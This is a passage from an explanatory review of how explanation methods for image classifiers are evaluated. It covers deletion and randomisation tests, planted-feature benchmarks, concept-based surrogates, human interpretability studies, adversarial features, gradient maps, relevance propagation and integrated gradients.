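Nobody can simply take a pixel out of an image, because something has to replace it. Fong and Vedaldi considered a constant colour, random noise and blur, each of which produces a new picture that may look like nothing in the training data. This caused problems when they used a program to search for the smallest deletion that would stop the network from recognising an object. For a photograph of a cup, the program drew elaborate swirls along the rim. For another photograph, it left a pole intact and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. The network's output fell because it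 responds erratically to strange pictures, so the marks revealed little about how it handles ordinary ones. Fong and Vedaldi got more sensible results by requiring simple, smooth masks that still worked after small shifts.

The choice of filling can also change how explanation methods rank, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found in deletion tests on one ResNet-50. Insertion tests gave more stable rankings. It also found that, among the fillings in use, those that removed information effectively made the image too unrealistic. A deletion score therefore means little unless the researcher reports what replaced the pixels, and a ranking that holds for only one filling is weak evidence.

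Suppressors cause a different problem, which better filling would not solve. Wilming and colleagues worked out what happens if deleting a feature means setting its weight to zero. In the sheep and goat example, suppose the daylight has an average of 0 and a variance of 4. Deleting the coat raises the mean squared error from 0 to 5, and deleting the wall raises it to 4. A heat map that marked the wall as almost as important as the coat would therefore pass the test. It would correctly show how much the network relies on each feature, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of what each feature reveals about the animal.

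### Randomising the weights

Another test changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed heat maps for a trained network, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers, and computed the maps again. They then worked downwards, layer by layer, until every weight was random. This erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal.

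Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation maps change when parts of a trained network are randomised. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which combines gradients with the activations of a late layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the labels were unrelated to the shapes.

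The experiment showed that judging maps by eye can be misleading. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. A person looking only at the outline would not have noticed that the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost at once.

Later work showed that the test is a poor way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that maps of pure noise score very well, because two unrelated noise maps have almost nothing in common. They also pointed out that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, whether their weights are trained or random, so the lake should stay blank on the map. In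 a ResNet-34, whose connections let activations skip layers, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated. When the team covered parts of the image with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, whereas it had done worse in the randomisation test.

The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on these images. A map that does not change at all when the whole network is randomized is still hard to defend. But changing is only a minimal requirement, and a map that changes more than another isn't necessarily more faithful.

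### Comparing with known features

Both tests lack a known correct answer to check against. Researchers can supply one by planting a feature in the training images, so they know in advance what the network could learn.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, they put it on half of each, which made it useless as a clue. The third had no watermarks. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their score for separating dogs from cats, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on images with the same pattern of watermarks and 0.79 on images where the watermark was unrelated to the animal.

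The team then gave every network the same test images with and without the watermark, and measured how much importance five heat-map methods assigned to the watermarked area compared with the whole image. If the maps showed what the networks had learned, the area should have stood out mainly for those that had learned the shortcut. But it stood out for all of them, including those that had never seen a watermark in training. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the measure, while its role in training explained at most 3%.

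This is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover spurious features by looking at such maps, but the maps may still have been faithful to the model. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one, so the watermark disturbed their output, and a faithful map could reasonably show it. Clark and colleagues knew the role of the watermark in the training data, but they did not know exactly how much each network relied on it for each image, so they could only partly check whether the maps were faithful.

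*Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the strength of a planted shortcut in 11 steps. As the shortcut becomes more reliable, a network can increasingly ignore the real content of the image, so the importance of real concepts should fall. But on photographs of faces, one concept-based method's importance values for these concepts rose sharply when the shortcut was always present, even though the classifier's accuracy on clean images had collapsed at that point.

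Planted features are also simpler than natural ones. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which uses a benchmark with planted features, leaves open whether its results hold for natural shortcuts in fields such as medical imaging. Missing an obvious watermark shows that a method is faulty, but a method that finds the watermark may still miss a faint difference between two hospitals' scanners.

### Kumar and Ahuja's test of concept-based explanations

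Most heat maps provide no way to calculate the network's output, which is partly why they are so awkward to test. Concept-based explanations are easier to test. A program extracts concepts from a layer's activations, and the explanation describes the activations as a mixture of these concepts and gives each one an importance for each class. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion as a test of these explanations because of the problems with filling and unrealistic inputs. Like Fong and Vedaldi, they measure faithfulness by how well the explanation predicts what the network does.

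Their test needs a surrogate, a second model that calculates class scores from the explanation alone. The surrogate multiplies the strength of each concept in the image by its importance for the class, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}_c = \sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\, p_{c,k}$$

where $p_{c,k}$ is the strength of concept $k$ for class $c$ and $\alpha_{c,k}$ is its importance. Kumar and Ahuja keep the surrogate this simple because it stands for the reasoning that a person has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. A more powerful surrogate could make up for a bad explanation. The one that came with an earlier method, ConceptSHAP, had about a million trainable weights of its own.

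They then compare the surrogate with the network over all the classes, using two measures. The first is the average error in the class scores. The second is half the sum of the errors in the probabilities, which is the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to different classes than the network does. Suppose the network scores a photograph 5 for sheep and 3 for goat, and the surrogate scores it 4 and 3. The average score error is 0.5. The network's probability for sheep is 88.1% and the surrogate's is 73.1%, so the probability error is 0.15. Both models rank sheep first, so a test that compared only their top classes would not detect these errors.

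To check their measure, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew. The first used the weights of the network's own last layer and was therefore perfect. The second kept the directions of those weights but had random importances, and the third was completely random. Their probability errors were 0, 0.862 and 0.883, which matches the known order. ICE's surrogate does not use the importances, so it still gave a perfect result for the second explanation. ConceptSHAP's surrogate had an error of 0.865 for the perfect explanation and only 0.125 for the completely random one.

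The main benchmark covered seven methods, each with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that classified photographs into 101 classes.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

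Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. CRAFT's explanations usually lead to the right class, but their probability error is about the same as the random explanation's. Even the sparse autoencoder puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. The lowest error also differed between networks, at 0.226 on an InceptionV3 and 0.567 on a VGG11.

Some of these methods do poorly. Most of them find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, so their goat concepts come from goat photographs and may give a meaningless goat score for a sheep. Kumar and Ahuja name this as a main cause of the errors. Testing all the classes is fair for single predictions, even if the goat concepts were never meant for photographs of sheep, because explaining why "goat" beat "sheep" requires a usable account of both scores for the same photograph.

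Only MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each concept by several directions instead of one, improved steadily as concepts were added, and they soon levelled off. HU-MCD's developers had used a deletion test to argue that it was more faithful than MCD. By Kumar and Ahuja's measure, it was more faithful only when both methods used few concepts.

Their test covers only a network's final layer, where each class score is a weighted sum of activations. In earlier layers, a concept's effect on a score is no longer a simple sum, and the surrogate does not apply. The measure also does not account for whether people can understand the concepts, so the sparse autoencoder would still rank first even if nobody could tell what any of its 505 concepts meant.

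## What counts as human-understandable terms

An explanation can be true of a network and still teach a person nothing, as with the farmer who was given a printout of the weights. Whether an explanation is in *understandable terms* depends on what the reader already knows and on the explanation's basic units, which can range from single pixels to whole sentences.

### From pixels to sentences

Suppose the network that learned to rely on grass and rock misclassifies the hill farmer's sheep as "goat". The company could explain the mistake in any of five vocabularies.

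| Vocabulary | Possible answer | What the farmer can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | A map of how steeply the goat score changes with each pixel | Which pixels matter most if they change slightly | What any group of pixels means to the network |
| Image regions | The lower half of the photograph, coloured red | Where the network found its evidence | Which property of that area counted |
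| Example images | Ten other photographs that the network labels "goat" | What kind of picture it groups with this one | Which of their shared properties counted |
| Named concepts | Rock +3, horns +1, fleece −1 | Which properties counted, and how much | Anything missing from the list of concepts |
| Sentences | "The animal is standing on bare rock" | How the properties relate to each other | How much each one counted |

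Heat maps use pixels or regions, so they show where a classifier looked but not what it responded to there. This is a practical problem in pathology, where classifiers examine images of tissue. A bright patch over a tumour could mean that the network responded to the shape of the cells or to the colour of the dye. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of more than 100 studies, finds that researchers mainly use explanation methods to produce pictures such as heat maps, which do not show whether the model is reasoning correctly. *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of computer vision, describes a gradual move from asking where a model looks to asking which concepts it uses.

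A viewer shown example images has to work out what they have in common. If ten images all show goats with horns standing on rock, a farmer will probably decide that the common feature is the horns, because farmers know that goats have horns.

Named concepts do this work for the viewer, but someone first has to label images with the concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied how much explanations depend on those images. In one example, a weighted sum of 37 concepts explains why a network labelled a photograph "bedroom", with bed counting +4.2, coffee table −1.5, sky +1.3, and so on. They then used two collections of labelled images to explain a single network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the first collection, but plaything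 and road with the second. The second also made "dog" important for cornfields.

The network was the same each time, so at least one explanation in each pair was misleading or badly incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the network's training data, but few such collections exist. They also found that many concepts are harder for a model to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. The median score for recognising a concept was 7.6%, against 37.5% for a scene, where 100% is perfect. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but all of these were harder to recognise than a bathroom, so it is doubtful that the network finds the toilet first and infers the bathroom from it.

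Sentences can express relations that a list of concepts leaves out, as in "a pale animal in front of dark rock". They are also the easiest kind of explanation to fake, because a fluent caption may be unrelated to how the classifier works.

### The radiologist and the engineer

When a classifier detects pneumonia in a chest X-ray, one explanation might be "consolidation in the right lower lobe", which means that fluid has filled part of the lung. A radiologist can check this against the image and the patient's symptoms, but an engineer sees only a pale patch. Another explanation might be "the score halves when a filter removes detail finer than three pixels". The engineer will suspect that the network has learned something about the scanner or the file format, but the radiologist can do little with this explanation because no sign of disease fits it.

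Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this difference in terms of cognitive chunks, the units into which people organise information. A clinician, for example, may already think of autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions, so an explanation can use the group as one unit. They suggest that experts may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model if it confirms facts they know. A hospital ethicist may care only whether the decisions are ethical.

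An expert vocabulary isn't fixed either. The pathology review warns that expert concept labels are expensive and that experts often disagree about them. If two pathologists apply a word to different cells, an explanation that uses the word will mean different things to them.

Experience with explanations may also matter. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports an online survey of students and research staff about three ways of explaining an image classifier. Respondents who had used explanation methods before tended to prefer ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with typical parts from the training images. Respondents new to these methods tended to prefer ACE, which groups similar image patches into concepts. But the survey measured preference, and people may prefer an explanation they misunderstand.

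### Testing whether people understand

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three kinds. An *application-grounded* evaluation uses real people and real tasks. For example, radiologists diagnose patients with and without the explanation, and researchers count the errors. A good comparison is how much a human colleague's explanation would have helped. A *human-grounded* evaluation uses real people and simpler tasks, so that researchers can recruit members of the public. A *functionally-grounded* evaluation replaces people with a formal stand-in for understanding, such as the number of concepts in an explanation. This costs less than experiments with people, but it makes sense only after such experiments have shown that the stand-in works.

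The simulation test is human-grounded. People see an image and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a counterfactual version, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. This version is better at detecting the farmer who simply names the animal, because that farmer would not suggest replacing the rock with grass to change the output from "goat" to "sheep".

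In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested heat maps on 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. How much a given method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios, so success in one is weak evidence of success in another.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested named concepts on 125 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and the interface added up the resulting scores for four classes. The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would lead to the network's answer, so a person who recognised every concept would have scored 100%.

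| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| 10 example images | (no such task) | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would give 25%, so every kind of explanation helped. But even with eight everyday words, people missed more than a quarter of the concepts they were shown. Named concepts were barely better than example images, and results varied so much between people that the difference means little.

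Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit mostly on preference: 82% of participants chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Prediction did not get noticeably worse between 8 and 32 concepts, and they did not test it with more than 32. They expect that developers looking for faults would accept longer explanations than the public would.

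Most simulation tests also do not check whether people know what an explanation *cannot* tell them, which matters a great deal for heat maps. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that participants did substantially better on questions that an explanation could answer than on questions beyond its scope. It recommends including questions beyond the explanation's scope, with "cannot tell from this explanation" as a possible answer. A farmer looking at a red patch over the rocks should choose that answer when asked whether the network responded to the rocks' colour or texture.

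### Matching units to words

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced an early way to measure understandable terms without asking people each time. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit in a convolutional network, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. They then compared the areas above that level with the areas that people had marked for each concept:

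$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if their intersection over union (IoU) exceeded 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts that had a detector in that layer.

The threshold is low enough that a unit and a concept covering equal areas need to overlap by only about 8%. That is still well above chance, since two random areas that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. But a unit that passes may also respond to much besides the concept in its label.

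Bau and colleagues asked people to check the labels. In the top convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, partly because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. The labels also depend on which images are used. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units using two parts of Broden, 60 of them got very different labels, including one that was labelled a pool-table detector using the first part and a horse detector using the second.

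In another experiment, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of a layer with random mixtures of them and adjusted the next step to undo the mixing. The network's output did not change, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They conclude that interpretability is separate from a network's ability to classify. Under the working definition, however, the mixed network is just as interpretable as the original for anyone who knows how to undo the mixing, because its behaviour is the same. The score measures how well single units match a list of words, which is only one way to explain a network.

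### A forced choice that people could pass without understanding

Later researchers went back to testing people. Participants usually see some images that strongly activate a unit and others that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used this test on 80 units in each of nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They concluded that larger models, larger datasets and newer designs had not made units easier to interpret.

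Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could pass the test by elimination. If the images that barely activate a unit are full of corn, a participant can reject the new image that contains corn without knowing what the unit detects. To check, they replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000). These reveal almost nothing about the unit, so people should have scored 50%.

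Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 participants). Both results are too far above 50% to be luck. The test therefore overrates models, some more than others.

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, at 83% to 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 scores higher, at about 26 points above its baseline (27 in the paper) compared with 23 for ResNet-50. This reversal is weaker evidence than the control itself because it depends on subtracting the baselines. A common correction for guessing instead divides each gain by the difference between the baseline and 100%. That gives 23 out of 40 for ResNet-50 and 26.4 out of 46.4 for ViT-B/32, or about 57% for both, so ResNet-50's original lead disappears under either method.

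### Where a feature is and what it is

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that had no wrong answers to eliminate, and used them to compare six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on images with class labels (supervised training). The other four were foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and CLIP and SigLIP, which were both trained on images with captions. All four were about the size of ViT-B.

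Because single units often respond to several things, the team used sparse autoencoders to extract directions. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they picked the three learned features that mattered most to each model's prediction. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering about 500 to 1,300 different features. For each feature, participants saw an artificial image that strongly activates it, nine real photographs that do the same, and heat maps of where it is active in those photographs.

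In the "where" task, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected to find the feature. The researchers compared the click with a heat map of that photograph. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a lower value than the map's average. A click above the average then scores

$$s = 50 + 50 \cdot \frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

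For example, if 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 85% of them scores 75. A similar formula covers clicks on below-average pixels, so 50 means chance and 100 means perfect for every feature, however large the area it covers.

In the "what" task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure plausibility, or how well each description matched the parts of the photographs where the feature was most active. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, with chance at 0.19. The researchers also measured agreement, or how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

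They recruited about 440 people and collected more than 15,000 responses. They analysed about 13,400 of these responses, from the 377 participants who passed the practice and attention checks.

| Model | Where | What: plausibility | What: agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
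| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on both tasks. This is a little less surprising given that supervised networks learn from categories that people chose. The size of the gap depends on the method used to make the heat maps. When the team rescored the same clicks with a second method, ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The plausibility result is more consistent, with a supervised network also ranking first and SigLIP last when scored with six other models that match images with text.

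People's confidence did not track their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest scores for "where" and for agreement and the second-lowest for plausibility. Across the six models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Asking people whether an explanation is clear therefore can't replace testing them on questions with right and wrong answers. *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (2026) also distinguishes understanding from ratings of liking, clarity or trust, and cites work in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect advice.

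Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy and with skill at dividing a picture into objects were all negative, though none was statistically significant. A clearer pattern is that people did better with models whose features are active in small, compact areas; the correlation between compactness and "where" scores was 0.91. DINOv3's training deliberately encourages such features, which may be why it did so much better than DINOv2.

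In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, an opinion paper from the same year, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that researchers have spent too much effort comparing explanation methods and too little comparing models. They want tests on the independent evaluators who have to certify a model, not on experts who are confirming what they already expect. They write that understanding can "only be measured, not inferred". The DINOv2 result is a good argument for this. But a ranking of models should also state whose understanding was measured. The 377 participants were native English speakers from an online recruitment site, and radiologists looking at X-rays might rank the same six models differently.

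### Patterns that people have no words for

Colin and colleagues suggest that the foundation models may have scored low because they developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. This possibility raises a serious objection to the *understandable terms* part of the definition. If a network uses patterns that people can't see or name, an explanation in human words will leave out part of its behaviour.

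The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these changes often affect patterns that help identify the class. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. A feature is useful if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero, where $y$ is 1 for a sheep and −1 for a goat. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an adversary makes the worst small change to every image. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 for sheep and −0.3 for goats. If an invisible change can shift its value by 0.5, the worst-case average is −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust.

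To show that networks use such features, they took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They changed each photograph invisibly so that a trained network put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", and every label would look wrong to a person. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

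| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary test photographs |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Invisible changes, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Invisible changes, each class always relabelled as the same other class | 43.7% |

Chance accuracy is 10%. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned the visible features would have called every dog a cat and scored below chance. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on features people cannot see, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also warn that methods that force explanations to look natural hide some of what the network uses.

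Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that two of the invited critics successfully repeated the experiments, although both had started out sceptical. One of the two, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that are only faults of one network, from which new networks learn nothing useful. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature, and the objection requires only that some do.

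Another reply is that the patterns may be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, in that they respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur together with something recognisable. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. This is weaker support because people chose from a set of labels and may have worked by elimination, as they could in the forced-choice test.

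Ilyas and colleagues' remedy is to change the network. They rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a network that resists adversarial changes. An ordinary network trained on these images had good accuracy and was much harder to fool. This may make future classifiers easier to explain, but it doesn't help with one that a hospital already has.

For an existing classifier, the best reply to Ilyas and colleagues is to extend the vocabulary. People can understand a term without being able to see what it refers to. A JPEG compression setting is hard to see, but "the network relies on the compression setting" is a clear and useful sentence. An engineer can also understand "fine detail that survives only at full resolution". Their conclusion is therefore too strong for engineers, though it may be right for farmers, who would learn very little from either phrase.

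New terms also make an explanation harder to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to use written rules to choose meals and medicines for imaginary aliens. Newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did. The rules didn't involve images, but an explanation that invents fifty names for patterns people can't see would probably be hard for anyone to follow.

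An explanation should state what its vocabulary fails to capture. In the study of six transformers, the extracted features accounted for about 72% of the variation in ViT-B's activations and 90% of SigLIP's. ViT-B, the model people understood best, was therefore among those with the most unexplained variation, and participants saw none of it.

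## Explaining a single prediction

The hill farmer wants to know why the network labelled one photograph of a sheep "goat". Explaining a prediction like this means identifying which parts or properties of an image $x$ produced the score $S_c(x)$ for a class $c$. Most methods identify only parts, which they show as a heat map.

The word "produced" could mean that a little more rock would raise the goat score, that rock makes up a share of the score, or that the score would fall if someone hid the rock. These quantities can differ even in a network with two inputs.

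### Rock and fleece

Suppose a tiny network computes its goat score from the amount of rock in the picture, $a$, and the amount of fleece, $b$:

$$f = \max(0,\; 2a - b)$$

For a photograph with $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the score is 4. Near these values, the score rises by 2 per unit of rock and falls by 1 per unit of fleece. Many researchers measure importance by squaring these slopes, which gives 4 for rock and 1 for fleece. Multiplying each slope by the amount present instead gives 6 for rock and −2 for fleece, which add up to the score.

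The squared slopes add up to 5, not to the score. They measure how sensitive the score is to small changes. In Montavon and colleagues' example of a car detector, squared slopes show "what makes this image more/less a car", while a method that divides up the score shows "what makes this image a car". A farmer who read 4 and 1 as shares of the score would think the fleece had counted slightly towards "goat", when it had counted against it. If the animal had no fleece, the squared slopes would still be 4 and 1, but the shares would be 6 and 0.

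### The gradient heat map

Simonyan and colleagues' map from 2013 belongs to the first kind. They began with a linear classifier, in which the size of each pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates its score:

$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

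One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes in $w$. Each pixel has three of them, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest, ignoring its sign:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

Because the sign is gone, the map can't show whether a pixel supports the class or counts against it.

Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to find objects. A map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they passed each one to a program that separates an object from its background by colour. They entered the results in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. This is respectable for a network trained only on class labels, without marked object locations.

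Slopes can mislead when a network already has all the evidence it can use. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a gradient map gives $x$ no importance, even though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Researchers call this saturation. In a photograph of a goat, the horns may be so obvious that making them slightly more prominent would not change the output, and a gradient map could leave them dark. The map would correctly show that small changes to the horns have no effect, but a viewer would probably conclude that the network had ignored them.

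Multiplying by the input doesn't help, because zero times 2 is still zero. The shares then don't add up to the output of 1. In networks built from units like the rock-and-fleece one, the shares always add up if the units have no added constants, but most real networks have such constants.

Gradient maps can also change abruptly. When Montavon and colleagues gradually moved a handwritten 2 across an image, the network's output changed fairly little, but the gradient-based explanations changed suddenly. A farmer who took two nearly identical photographs might get two quite different maps.

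### Relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed dividing the class score among the input pixels. The procedure starts at the output, where the total "relevance" equals the class score. Each unit distributes its relevance among the units that feed it, and the total stays the same from layer to layer down to the pixels. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, which splits at each junction of a circuit without loss.

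A rule determines how each unit splits its relevance. One of the simplest is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^{+}}{\sum_{i} a_{i} w_{ik}^{+}}\, R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the upper layer, $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ below it, and $w_{jk}^{+}$ is the weight between them if it is positive and zero otherwise. Only units that pushed the activation up get a share. In the rock-and-fleece network, rock therefore gets all 4 and fleece gets 0.

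A more general rule multiplies the positive shares by a number $\alpha$ and subtracts the negative ones multiplied by $\beta$, where $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The simple rule has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, rock gets 8 and fleece gets −4. Three different explanations (4 and 0, 6 and −2, 8 and −4) add up to the same score, so a correct total is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

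Montavon and colleagues chose between the rules largely by experience. The second rule worked well on one convolutional network, and the first was more stable on a deeper one. If neither gives a satisfactory map, they advise trying other rules and keeping the one that does best in a deletion test. The farmer's map would then depend on a setting the farmer never sees and on whatever replaced the deleted pixels in the test.

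Shares that add up do have a practical advantage, because people can total them over any area. According to Montavon and colleagues, Lapuschkin and colleagues totalled relevance inside and outside a box around the object in 2016 to measure how much a classifier relied on context. Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared two classifiers that were about equally accurate on horses. For one photograph, the deep network's relevance followed the outline of the horse, but an older kind of model relied mostly on a copyright tag found on many of the horse pictures.

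Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance propagation can depend on how a network is wired. They constructed two small networks that give the same output for every input:

$$\max(0,\; \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\; \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2))$$

At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both networks output 1, but the tested version of relevance propagation divided that output between the inputs differently for each network. Someone who cares about mechanism might accept this, since the networks' internal steps differ. Under the working definition, it is a fault. The networks behave identically, so at least one of the explanations must be wrong about that behavior.

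The rules also have to fit the architecture. Researchers developed them for convolutional networks, and the standard ones often fail on vision transformers. AttnLRP, a newer version, adds rules for attention layers.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, avoids saturation by measuring slopes along a whole path instead of at one point. It needs a baseline, an image $x'$ that stands for the absence of evidence, usually a black one. A program fades gradually from the baseline to the photograph, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by how much that pixel changed:

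$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in $x$ gives $x$ a share of 1, which is the whole output.

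The shares always add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline. The program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the shares add up to this difference and adding steps if they don't. They also proved that the method gives the same result for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. With a baseline of zero, it gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks in the pair above.

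When applied to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the method marked a few small areas that looked like lesions. The edges of the lesions counted towards the predicted grade, while the interiors counted against it. An unsigned gradient map could not have shown this difference.

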